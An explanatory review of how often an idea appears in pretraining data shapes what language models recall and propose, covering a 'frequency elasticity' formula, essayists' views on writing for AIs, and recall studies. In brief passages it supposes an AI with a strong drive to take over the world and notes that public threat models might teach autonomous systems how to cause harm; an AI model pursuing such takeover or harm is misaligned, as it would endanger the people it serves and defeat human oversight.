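# How the frequency of an idea in pretraining data shapes which plans language models propose

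## From training text to a proposed plan

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, its pretraining corpus, in which some ideas appear millions of times and others a handful. People now ask these models for facts and also for plans, such as what to study, what to build, or which experiment to run. The models may propose whatever appeared most often in their training text. How far they do so is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a model that states a fact and one that decides what to work on.

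The question matters in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Safety researchers publish agendas that set out which problems to work on and how, and later models can be trained on these agendas. Some researchers are also building automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and revise experiments on making models behave as intended. If the frequency of an idea in training data influences what these agents propose, the amount written about an agenda could affect which research they do, regardless of the agenda's merits.

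### How text becomes a proposal

When someone asks a model to name three projects that would make AI safer, the answer depends first on pretraining. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

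A simple way to predict the next word is to count, as *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does. To estimate the chance that a word follows a phrase, it divides the number of times the word follows the phrase by the number of times the phrase occurs. If "the best safety project is" preceded one project ten times as often as another, it would rate the first ten times as likely. Using the longest matching stretch of preceding text, it correctly predicted the next token in human writing 47% of the time, though it was poor at recalling facts. A neural language model can draw on many differently worded passages at once, so its probabilities need not match any single count.

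Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and might respond to a request for three projects with another question or an imagined forum reply. Developers therefore train it further, starting with midtraining on a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human or AI preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. These later stages use much less data than pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training.

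Post-training can strongly affect a model's outputs even though it uses little data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They scored the mismatch between the answers and the target from 0 (none) to 1 (total). In the OLMo 2 family, the mismatch rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the finished one, as the models settled on fewer answers. This is one form of homogenisation, in which repeated answers, or answers from different models, come to resemble one another.

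The prompt also shapes the answer. "Name three projects for a small university group" calls for a different list from "name three projects for a government". Many systems also search the web or a file store and add the results to the prompt before the model answers. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that such retrieval made factual answers less dependent on how often the relevant facts appeared in pretraining. Some dependence remained because the retrieval systems did slightly better on well-documented facts. For a request about safety projects, a search tool could return an obscure proposal or more pages about a famous one.

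The last step is sampling, in which a separate rule picks a token using the probabilities the model has produced. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the probabilities and then draws at random. Nucleus sampling draws at random from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to cover a set share of the total probability, such as 95%. Because random draws can produce different answers to the same prompt, researchers who want to know what a model tends to propose ask many times and count the answers.

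A language model that samples its answers at random can still give the same answer most of the time. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 about half the time. In some of their other tests, the leading option was ahead of the runner-up by more than 14 units of natural log odds, or over a million to one, and no available temperature setting could have produced the intended proportions.

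### Recall, salience, preference and action

A request for three safety projects shows why it is useful to distinguish the ideas a model produces first from everything it has learned. Two possible projects are interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and a shutdown drill, which here means a rehearsal of how an operator would halt a misbehaving system.

Recall means producing correct information about something when asked for it directly. A model that can explain what a shutdown drill involves has passed a test of recall. Salience is how readily a model names an idea when the request does not mention it. The same model might leave shutdown drills off its list of three in all of a hundred attempts. Preference is choosing one option over others when all of them are in view, as when a model is shown the two projects and asked which deserves the money. Action is what the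 model works on when it has the resources to do so, such as a budget, some computers and a week.

Open-ended planning is the broader activity of proposing what to do, or how to do it, when many answers would be acceptable. The list of three is a small example, and an automated alignment researcher choosing its next experiment is a larger one. Salience matters a great deal because a model cannot weigh an option that never comes up. But an agent may draw up a long list, compare the entries, and choose one it would not have named first.

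Experiments show gaps between these abilities. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality would probably eat or wear, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Some items that were extremely common in the corpus and tied to no particular culture, such as chicken and rice, came up for more than half of the cultures. None of these answers was wrong, but they took places that more distinctive answers could have filled. In the random-draw experiments, GPT-4o was almost exactly right when it described the target proportions in one reply, with an average mismatch of 0.03, but the mismatch was 0.52 when it produced the draws one at a time. A model's correct description is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Recall rises with corpus frequency, but showing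 the same for salience, preference or action requires separate evidence.

### Counting how often an idea appears

Corpus frequency is how often an idea appears in the pretraining corpus. Researchers count the documents that contain the idea, individual mentions of it, or occurrences of one exact wording, and these counts can differ. For example, a long report on shutdown drills might add one to the document count and two hundred to the mention count.

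Exact wordings are the easiest to count. The infini-gram search engine stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens of open text this way, and a count on one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to less than half the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes, including three web crawls from early 2025.

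The same idea can be worded in different ways, however. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that writers also call "the Bills", "Buffalo" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses the short forms, and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. The paper's alternative combines links made by human editors, software that matches names to entries in a knowledge base (entity linking) and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages it retrieved were relevant, while for string search the share fell as low as 27% as the number of passages grew.

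Entity linking also lets researchers count how often two entities appear in the same document. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since 33% of the 300 selected documents they checked contained enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, distinguish entity frequency, which counts every name for a thing, from surface frequency, which counts a single name. The distinction matters because, in a preliminary test with Pythia-12B, switching to another name for the same person or thing changed whether the model answered correctly in 23.7% of cases.

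Research ideas are harder to count in training text than football teams, partly because many have no entry in any knowledge base. A search for "shutdown drill" would return text about power stations and schools, and would miss an essay on "practising with the off switch". Anyone counting safety projects has to decide which wordings belong to which project, and the frequencies will depend partly on those decisions.

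All of these methods need access to the training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) distinguishes fully open releases, which include the training data and intermediate versions of the model, from open-weights releases, which include only the final model. Developers of proprietary models don't release even the final model. Nishida and colleagues could run counts on the corpora of ten of the 13 models they tested. Researchers can't do this for most widely used models, so they use proxies instead.

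When a model's training data isn't public, another corpus can serve as a proxy. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the open Dolma corpus in place of the tested models' undisclosed training data. There is some support for this approach, because ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave very similar results across five public corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. It is uncertain whether rankings of niche research topics would be as similar, since one corpus may include a specialist forum that another leaves out.

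A more distant proxy counts something outside the training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used the number of scholarly works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research. They say they had no access to the training corpus of any model they tested. They also note that more papers on a topic can mean more distinct facts as well as more repetition of the same ones, and that their measure cannot separate the two.

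### The frequency elasticity

It helps to have a number for how strongly frequency pulls on a proposal. The following model is an analytic device for organising evidence, and no experiment has established it as a law. Let A and B be two ideas a model might propose. Then:

log(odds of A over B) = *a* × log(frequency of A / frequency of B) + fit to the request + effect of post-training + effect of context

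The multiplier *a* is the frequency elasticity, which is how much the log odds of proposing an idea rise for each unit rise in the log of its corpus frequency, all else equal. Suppose interpretability is ten times as frequent as shutdown drills and the other terms are zero. With *a* = 1, the model favours interpretability by 10 to 1, as it would if it proposed ideas in proportion to their frequency. With *a* = 0.5 the odds are about 3.2 to 1, and with *a* = 0 they are even.

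A value above 1 means amplification, in which the model's proposals are more lopsided than its corpus. A value between 0 and 1 means compression, in which the model still proposes the common idea more often, but by a smaller ratio than in the corpus. The table applies this arithmetic to three invented ideas that appear in the corpus in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, and shows the chance of each coming up in a single proposal.

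| Elasticity | Common idea | Middling idea | Rare idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| *a* = 0.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| *a* = 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |
| *a* = 2 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

Compression can still leave a very wide gap because frequencies vary so widely. The topics that Smith and colleagues studied ranged from 32 scholarly works to about 1,200,000. If corpus frequencies had the same ratio, an elasticity of 0.5 would still favour the most common topic over the rarest by about 190 to 1.

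The other terms in the formula can reverse this result. If the request came from a power company worried about emergencies, shutdown drills might fit it fifty times better, and the odds at *a* = 1 would change from 10 to 1 against them to 5 to 1 in favour. Post-training may raise the odds of a particular idea regardless of its frequency, which is the added term in the formula, or it may change *a*.

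Post-training gives us reasons to expect some amplification. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who compare answers for post-training systematically favour familiar text, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that subtle biases in such comparisons easily pass into the finished model. Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers without any human bias. In a small simulation with three equally correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that whichever answer the model tried more often received more reinforcement, until it crowded out the other two. This happened faster and more predictably when one answer had a head start. None of these works measured an elasticity, but if frequency gives an idea its head start, these processes would push *a* upwards.

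The sampling temperature also affects the elasticity *a*. In a choice between two single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log odds, so an elasticity of 1 behaves like an elasticity of 2. An estimate of *a* therefore applies only to the model and settings used to measure it.

The closest precedent for the formula is Chan, Huang and colleagues' *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and predicted the models' choices from the log ratio of mentions, the log ratio of true sizes and the order of the names in the question. France has about 211 million mentions in their corpus and Brazil 67 million, so frequency alone, at *a* = 1, would favour France by roughly 3 to 1. Brazil is about fifteen times larger, and a model answers correctly when the size term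 outweighs the frequency term. They rescaled every variable before fitting, so their results show which one best predicts the choice but do not give a value for *a*.

Using a proxy for training text distorts the estimate in a predictable direction. If a tenfold increase in papers on a topic brings only a fivefold increase in training text, a model with a true elasticity of 1 would appear to have an elasticity of about 0.7 when measured against papers.

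### When the common idea is also the better one

People write more about ideas that are important or useful, so an idea's frequency tends to rise with its merit. This is the main obstacle to interpreting any link between corpus frequency and what a model proposes. A model that lists interpretability first may be reproducing what appeared most often in its training data, or it may have learned good reasons to consider interpretability valuable.

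Leaving merit out can greatly inflate the estimated elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.2, and a project that is ten times as frequent as another is also better by enough to triple its odds on merit alone. The combined odds are about 4.8 to 1. A researcher who ignored merit would report an elasticity of nearly 0.7 and conclude that frequency largely determines which project the model proposes.

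Other studies have had to deal with similar confounds. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the log of a country's mentions and the log of its land area, so picking the more frequently mentioned country is a decent way to guess which of two is larger. To separate frequency from size, they asked which country is smaller, a question for which the more frequently mentioned country is usually the wrong answer. Early in training, the largest model's choices still tended to follow frequency. In online shopping, Tan and colleagues found that simple averages of past ratings predicted a shopper's score for a product as well as the language-model methods they compared, without modeling personal taste. They corrected for this by comparing shoppers who had bought the same product at around the same time and subtracting each shopper's usual rating. Kandpal and colleagues worried that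 questions about rare facts might simply be harder, but people who had the source text were most accurate on exactly those questions, which counts against that explanation.

Each of these checks used a measure of merit or difficulty from outside the corpus: area in square kilometres, a shopper's own ratings, or human accuracy. Safety projects have no measure as convenient as these. Expert ratings are the obvious substitute, but the experts have read the same literature and wrote much of it, so their ratings may favour much-discussed projects for some of the same reasons a model does.

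## Four views of what decides a model's proposals

The elasticity formula has terms for an idea's frequency, its fit to the request, post-training and context. People who think about how writing influences language models disagree about what matters most. Some believe that repetition in the pretraining corpus determines what models propose. Others think the main influence is post-training, the assignment and documents a model is given, or the model's own reasoning, which might reach good ideas no matter how rarely they appear in print.

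Much of the argument comes from a debate about "writing for AIs", which means publishing text for future models to read. Most of the participants are essayists and most of their evidence is anecdotal, but their reasons are specific enough to give predictions that experiments can test.

### Repetition in the corpus

Dan Kagan-Kans's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (2025) traces serious discussion of the subject to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on AI. In *You Should Write More Online* (2024), Branwen argues that much of the value of recent writing is "simply to get stuff into LLMs" (large language models), and says he would pay to ensure that training corpora include his website. He reasons that because a model learns by predicting text, writing is one of the few ways people outside the leading AI companies can influence it. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he compares writing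 to voting, where the votes are "tokens it has to predict", and says that a value or preference nobody has written down does not exist for the AI.

Branwen also thinks early text may count for more than later text. Developers increasingly train models on material that other models wrote, so an idea in an early corpus could pass from one generation of models to the next. He offers two anecdotes as evidence that writing can influence models. Models sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern" when a conversation turns to what they are. He reports that Janus, another pseudonymous writer on AI, traces this to Branwen's early writings on GPT-3, published when almost nobody else was asking what it might be like to be a language model. He also says that current models treat the journalist Kevin Roose badly because of Roose's published conversations with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot.

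Neither anecdote shows that repetition was the cause. The story about the mentor character suggests that a small amount of text can have a large effect if it has little competition. The elasticity formula gives the same result, because it depends on an idea's frequency relative to its rivals. With an elasticity of 1, one more essay on an idea that already has 1,000 raises its odds by 0.1%, while one more essay on an idea that has only two raises them by 50%. A developer that repeated all of an idea's documents ten times would multiply its odds by ten. Repetition could therefore have a large effect even if adding one more essay on a popular subject has little.

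The economist Tyler Cowen's aim in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025) is more immediate: to reach people. He uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to follow, so "persuading the LLMs, even a smidgen, boosts your influence". He also recommends being nice to the models. He reasons that they have learned human norms of reciprocity and might pass on the ideas of writers who recognise their importance. Cowen calls this conjecture. It differs from a claim about frequency because it implies that one friendly essay could count for more than ten indifferent ones.

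In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, Sean Goedecke argues that a text's influence on a model depends on how heavily the training set represents it and how well it fits the model's overall "personality". He doubts that flattery works any better on language models than on Google's rankings. He adds that a well-known post can become frequent in a corpus because far more people discuss it than read it, so the corpus contains much more talk about the post than copies of it. His example is "glue work", a term that the engineer Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded coordination that holds teams together. GPT-5 immediately uses the term when asked about coordination work.

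This is an example of salience, because the request did not contain the term. But it is only one example, and "glue work" may be both common in the corpus and quick to come up because it is a good name for the work it describes.

Patrick McKenzie, in *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*, comes closest to a claim about planning. McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, says that people underrate the benefit of "being in the weights", which means having their work absorbed into a model's internal numbers. He used to ghostwrite letters for people in disputes with their banks, and he estimates that models have now written more such letters in his style than he ever had time to write. His guest, Max Spero, who runs a company that detects AI-generated text, points out that a new programming language starts at a disadvantage because models have not learned it and won't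 recommend it. McKenzie agrees that what models have already learned has "a huge amount of gravity", and expects this influence to grow as people defer to models more.

Choosing a programming language is an early step in many software plans, so this would affect what gets built. It could also reinforce itself. If models recommend languages that are already common, programmers will write more code in them, and those languages will make up an even larger share of the next corpus.

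These beliefs affect how the people who hold them publish. In an earlier conversation, *Getting better at LLMs, with Zvi Mowshowitz* (2025), McKenzie suggests that writers who charge for access should consider making articles free after a set period, such as 60 days or a year, when the articles are no longer valuable as news but can still enter training data. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that being left out of the training set by accident "would be a disaster".

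Other supporters of the repetition view propose that AI developers generate large numbers of stories and conversations in which AI systems help and protect people, add these to the pretraining data, and remove or give less weight to text in which AI turns on humanity. They argue that a model learns from such text what an AI is like, that post-training does not fully erase what it learned, and that changing the mix of documents costs little compared with the rest of pretraining. Some researchers have tested this by varying the amount and kind of text about AI in a model's pretraining data.

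*Consider keeping your threat models private* applies similar reasoning to individual authors, arguing that public descriptions of how AI might cause harm may make autonomous systems more likely to cause it. If so, more text about a safety agenda might lead models to propose the agenda's research, but it might also teach them the failures that the agenda has to describe.

### Post-training

In *Writing For The AIs* (2025), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten asks whether a good argument for atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. His "boring answer" is that it would not, because "alignment will dominate training data", where alignment means the training developers use to make a model behave as they intend. He argues that companies will train models to be neutral about religion because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the corpus. If they did not, he thinks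 the other traits they trained into a model would still shift its religious opinions, as he says training for helpfulness pulls models towards Buddhism.

Alexander's argument therefore covers both deliberate and accidental effects of post-training. The case for deliberate effects is strongest on subjects where a wrong answer would embarrass a company. Companies have much more reason to control what a model says about religion than which of two interpretability methods it suggests to a graduate student. If post-training shapes research ideas, then, it must do so mainly by accident. For example, if raters prefer proposals that sound practical, training could lead the model to propose more practical-sounding projects and fewer theoretical ones without anyone intending it.

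Another reason to take post-training seriously, despite the small amount of data it uses, is that it can reward or penalise a model's advice directly. Pretraining on an essay about shutdown drills makes a model better at continuing such essays, and any effect on its advice is indirect.

The random-draw tests on OLMo 2 support part of this view, since the models' answers became less varied at each stage of post-training. But a model's answers can narrow without changing their ranking. If interpretability is the most common proposal both before post-training, at 50%, and afterwards, at 90%, post-training has amplified the corpus's ranking rather than overturned it. The strong form of the post-training view requires evidence that post-training moves ideas up or down the ranking.

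Goedecke thinks that shaping the character of future models by writing for them is pointless. Even if it worked, Goedecke argues, AI companies would probably take over the process and instil whatever beliefs were most useful to them. This is a good argument against relying on individual essays, but a weaker one against the influence of the corpus, because a company could instil those beliefs through pretraining text as well as through post-training.

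Alexander also says his prediction would fail if training methods changed substantially from today's, or if AI systems somehow overcame their alignment training. He addresses those cases with a separate argument about reasoning.

### The assignment, the documents and the results

McKenzie values being in the training data, but his advice on using models provides much of the support for another view, that the immediate context decides what a model proposes. In their conversation, he and Mowshowitz both recommend writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before every conversation. In his, McKenzie says that he has an engineering degree and asks models to push back when they disagree with him. He says a good system prompt transforms the quality of the answers.

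Even irrelevant context can outweigh training. McKenzie, who paints miniature models, once asked ChatGPT to remember that he uses Vallejo paints. It later mentioned the paints occasionally in research on payment methods. Very little writing about payments is likely to mention Vallejo, so the stored sentence is a more likely explanation than corpus frequency. Mowshowitz says anyone who wants a model's generic answer should use a private window, because otherwise it is hard to tell how much the answer reflects the person asking.

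Documents can also reach a model through live search, without any training. Companies have begun trying to get their pages into the results that models retrieve, a practice called "generative engine optimisation". According to Mowshowitz, practitioners focus on predicting what models will search for. McKenzie observes that models often use generic queries of six to ten words, and that ranking first for a ten-word query is much easier than ranking first for a contested phrase about cheap mortgages. A new page could therefore influence a model's proposals as soon as a search engine lists it, even if the corpus contained little text on the subject.

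Feedback is the last part of the context view. McKenzie thinks that models work best when they can check their output against a known truth or a set of tests. He imagines that Spero invents a programming language called MaxLang, which would appear nowhere in the training data. Spero could give a model the language's specification, ask for a program that fetches web pages, and tell it to keep working until the tests pass. By this account, the specification and the tests make up for the missing training data.

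MaxLang is a thought experiment and a favourable case for the context view, because the user has already chosen both the language and the program, and the model only has to carry out the plan. The example also depends on pretraining, because McKenzie has the model base its work on an existing program in another language. Tests can only rank what a model has tried. An automated alignment researcher that never thinks of a shutdown drill will get no results showing that the drill is a good idea. Many safety questions also lack a quick test, so whatever the model would have proposed anyway has more influence.

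### Reasoning

The reasoning view holds that capable models will work out good ideas for themselves. Alexander argues for it by asking how an essay on religion would affect a model if post-training did not settle the matter. If the model took a weighted average of everything in its corpus, the essay would have little effect among thousands of years of writing on the subject, and a few people who published 5,000 novels each might outweigh everyone else. If the model reasoned about the question, a superintelligent one could go far beyond the essay. A well-written essay would matter only if the model was responsive enough to arguments to recognize its quality but not capable enough to do without it. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that result.

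He expects his own usefulness to shrink in this way. GPT sometimes refers him to his own past blog posts when he asks about a subject, and he is glad if it refers other readers to them too. For now, he says, models depend on him to review and summarise the evidence on a topic, but within a few years they could do it just as well themselves.

Some alignment researchers have applied the same reasoning to their own field. They argue that an AI system capable of taking over the world could come up with any idea in the safety literature by itself, and that a small amount of training text would not remove a system's strong drive to take over. They therefore see worrying about which safety writing enters the corpus as a distraction from more important work. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, made a milder version of the point to Kagan-Kans. He said that if models reason more for themselves as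 they improve, human writing may still have some influence on them, but "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence".

One reply is that models will at some stage be capable enough to plan research or design their successors, but not capable enough to foresee every way that work could go wrong. Published warnings could matter a great deal then. Another is that safety writing in the corpus could make models better at safety research relative to other AI research, which would be valuable if models end up doing much of the research.

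Branwen accepts much of the reasoning view. In 2024 he thought AI might be able to write essays like his within a few years, so he was trying to concentrate on what a model could not work out, such as preferences and judgments. As he puts it, "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". A safety agenda contains both kinds of material. A capable model might reconstruct its arguments and many of its proposed experiments, but it would be much harder to reconstruct the result of an unpublished experiment, or how a group of people weighs one risk against another.

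Reasoning should also have the most influence where one answer is clearly best. In open-ended planning, many answers are acceptable. A model asked for three safety projects could think carefully and still find twenty that seem about equally good. Its choice among them would then have to depend on something other than merit, and an obvious candidate is how often each idea appeared in the pretraining data.

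### Where the views agree and where they part

Several of these views can be true at once. Corpus frequency may determine which ideas a model considers, and post-training, context or reasoning may determine which it picks. Spero's example of asking ChatGPT for a restaurant in Brooklyn fits this description. The model has learned of a few highly rated places, and it recommends the same ones to everybody because its answers have narrowed to the most common options.

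Suppose a model draws up a short list of safety projects and then chooses one. Interpretability is always on the list, and shutdown drills are on it 5% of the time. Post-training has made the model favour shutdown drills by 4 to 1 whenever both appear. The model will still propose shutdown drills only 4% of the time. A researcher who counted the model's proposals would conclude that frequency determines them, but one who asked it to choose between the two projects would conclude that post-training does.

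Drawing up more lists could change the outcome. With 60 independent lists, an agent would have about a 95% chance of including shutdown drills at least once, and it would probably then choose them, which would look like a success for reasoning. But lists from the same model are not independent, and homogenisation may make an idea so unlikely to appear that more lists hardly help.

The four views predict different results if someone doubled the amount of text about an agenda and changed nothing else. The repetition view predicts that models would propose the agenda more often, by an amount that depends on the elasticity. If post-training decides, the increase might show up in the base model and then mostly disappear from the finished assistant. If context decides, the new text would matter mainly when a search retrieved it. The reasoning view predicts an effect that shrinks as models become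 more capable.

The table gives each view's predictions in a strong form so that evidence can distinguish the views. Most entries are inferences from the arguments above, since few proponents have made predictions this specific.

| Question | Repetition decides | Post-training decides | Context decides | Reasoning decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can a model recall? | Recall rises steadily with corpus frequency | Pretraining supplies the facts, and post-training affects which ones the model will give | Frequency matters little once a document supplies the fact | Frequency matters for arbitrary facts and less for those a model can work out |
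| What does it name unprompted? | The most frequent ideas | Ideas that post-training rewarded, including some rare ones | Whatever the request and documents bring up | Ideas that best serve the goal, especially given time to think |
| Does the corpus's ranking survive post-training? | Yes, perhaps in exaggerated form | No, and developers with different methods produce different rankings | Partly, but a detailed prompt outweighs what remains | Less and less, as training improves reasoning |
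| Which research ideas does it propose? | Those with the most text about them | Those that resemble highly rated answers | Those suggested by the papers and data at hand | Good ones, even if little text exists about them |
| What do agents choose to work on? | Agendas with more text get more work | Work that fits the developer's training, with little effect from extra text | The assignment at first, then whatever gets results | The most valuable work they can identify, whatever its frequency |

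## Does frequency decide what a model can recall?

If a model can't recall an existing idea, it can't propose it from memory, so a limit on recall would also limit its plans. The repetition view predicts that recall rises steadily with corpus frequency. Most research on this prediction uses questions with short factual answers, such as where someone was born or who wrote a paper.

### Counting documents, then deleting them

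In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. Accuracy rose with the number of documents in every model they tested. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

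Counting both names together was important because, among questions where fewer than five documents contained the pair, neither the subject's own count nor the answer's own count correlated with accuracy. A model could therefore be trained on many documents about interpretability and many about a certain research group without learning that the group works on interpretability.

The researchers also ran a causal test. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped questions by the number of documents linked to them (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), picked 100 questions from each group, deleted every document linked to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had lost only a few, accuracy barely changed, because the first model had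 rarely answered them correctly to begin with.

This is good evidence that the documents caused the recall, but it does not show how much each additional document contributes. The deletions also removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably lowered all its scores a little.

Later experiments controlled how often models saw a fact. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed paraphrases of them into pretraining text at set rates. Models that had never seen a fact scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about it, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Rewriting History*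 (2025) found effects in the same direction when it added or removed real documents, but adding them did not guarantee that a model learned a fact, and removing them did not always prevent it.

### Frequency predicts averages better than single facts

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. After 20 billion tokens, a fact's frequency was only weakly related to whether the model could recall it. By 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the log of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.95, and at 1.7 trillion tokens it was 0.93.

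Despite this high correlation, the counts were little help in predicting which facts the model could recall in Arabic or English. The researchers tested a simple rule for each language, which predicts that the model can recall a fact if the fact's count is above a threshold. The best threshold for Arabic gave the right prediction for 988 of the 1,197 facts. But the model could recall only 210 of the facts in Arabic, so predicting that it could recall none of them would have been right 987 times. In English, after the researchers removed facts whose names are spelled the same way in another language, the rule was right for only 4 more of the 914 facts than a constant prediction that the model could recall every fact.

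The rule can fail despite the high correlation because each probability of recall is an average over a group of facts, which hides the exceptions. Pooling the languages probably also raised the correlation, since English facts were generally frequent and the model recalled most of them.

Of the 210 facts the model got right in Arabic, 209 fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. But the cases were concentrated in subjects like continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been lucky guesses. Transfer can also be very weak. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Gaber and colleagues trained on two languages, training on an invented fact in one language helped about 6% as much as training on it in the language of the question.

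Even within one language, a model's answer can depend on which name the question uses. In Nishida and colleagues' tests, Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less standard name worked better. Small changes in spelling or punctuation did little harm, but abbreviations often changed the result.

They then measured how closely each kind of count correlated with accuracy when the other was held constant. For Pythia-12B, this partial correlation was 0.14 for the combined count of all a subject's names and 0.07 for the count of the particular name in the question. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help a little with questions that use another. But both correlations are small, and even the larger accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that the other count leaves unexplained.

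If models recall research ideas the way they recall people and places, writing that uses an agenda's old name would only partly help them recall it under a new one. Similarly, if three groups described the same agenda in three vocabularies, their combined writing would help less than if they had used the same terms.

Recall also depends on when a fact appears in training. Gottesman and colleagues found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a 1-billion-parameter model learned and forgot, and that the model learned new facts at the highest rate in the last stretch of training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of existing models on updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person or place had appeared in its original pretraining data. Models learned updates about common entities,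 though these later faded, and never learned some updates about rare entities. Models might likewise fail to learn about an obscure agenda from a burst of text late in training.

### A formula for frequency and model size

Smith and colleagues combined frequency and model size in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, arranged in six groups that each ran from broad to narrow. The economics group, for example, went from economics itself (767,282 works in the OpenAlex index) through mobile banking (17,971) to microfinance loan repayment (1,341).

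The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service searched for each one and scored its accuracy by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1. One researcher co-founded the service, so the other four checked its reliability. In that check, the service's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

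The formula is:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, and got α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum inside the brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, and the predicted quality is 0.35. The table gives predictions for other combinations.

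| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The two variables explain 60% of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size explains 42% by itself, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points. The paper also reports that the formula's variables explain 74 to 94% of the variation within individual families of models, such as Llama. However, each family's fit used three to six models, and a line can fit three points closely by chance.

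Quality rose with the number of works on a topic in 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average score. It did well on most topics, so frequency could make little difference, but it still scored much lower on preventing school dropout in rural areas (0.43) than on climate change (0.90).

The smallest models filled gaps in their knowledge with common titles and names. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B produced an author called Smith for all 24 topics. Larger models correctly recalled more obscure work. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

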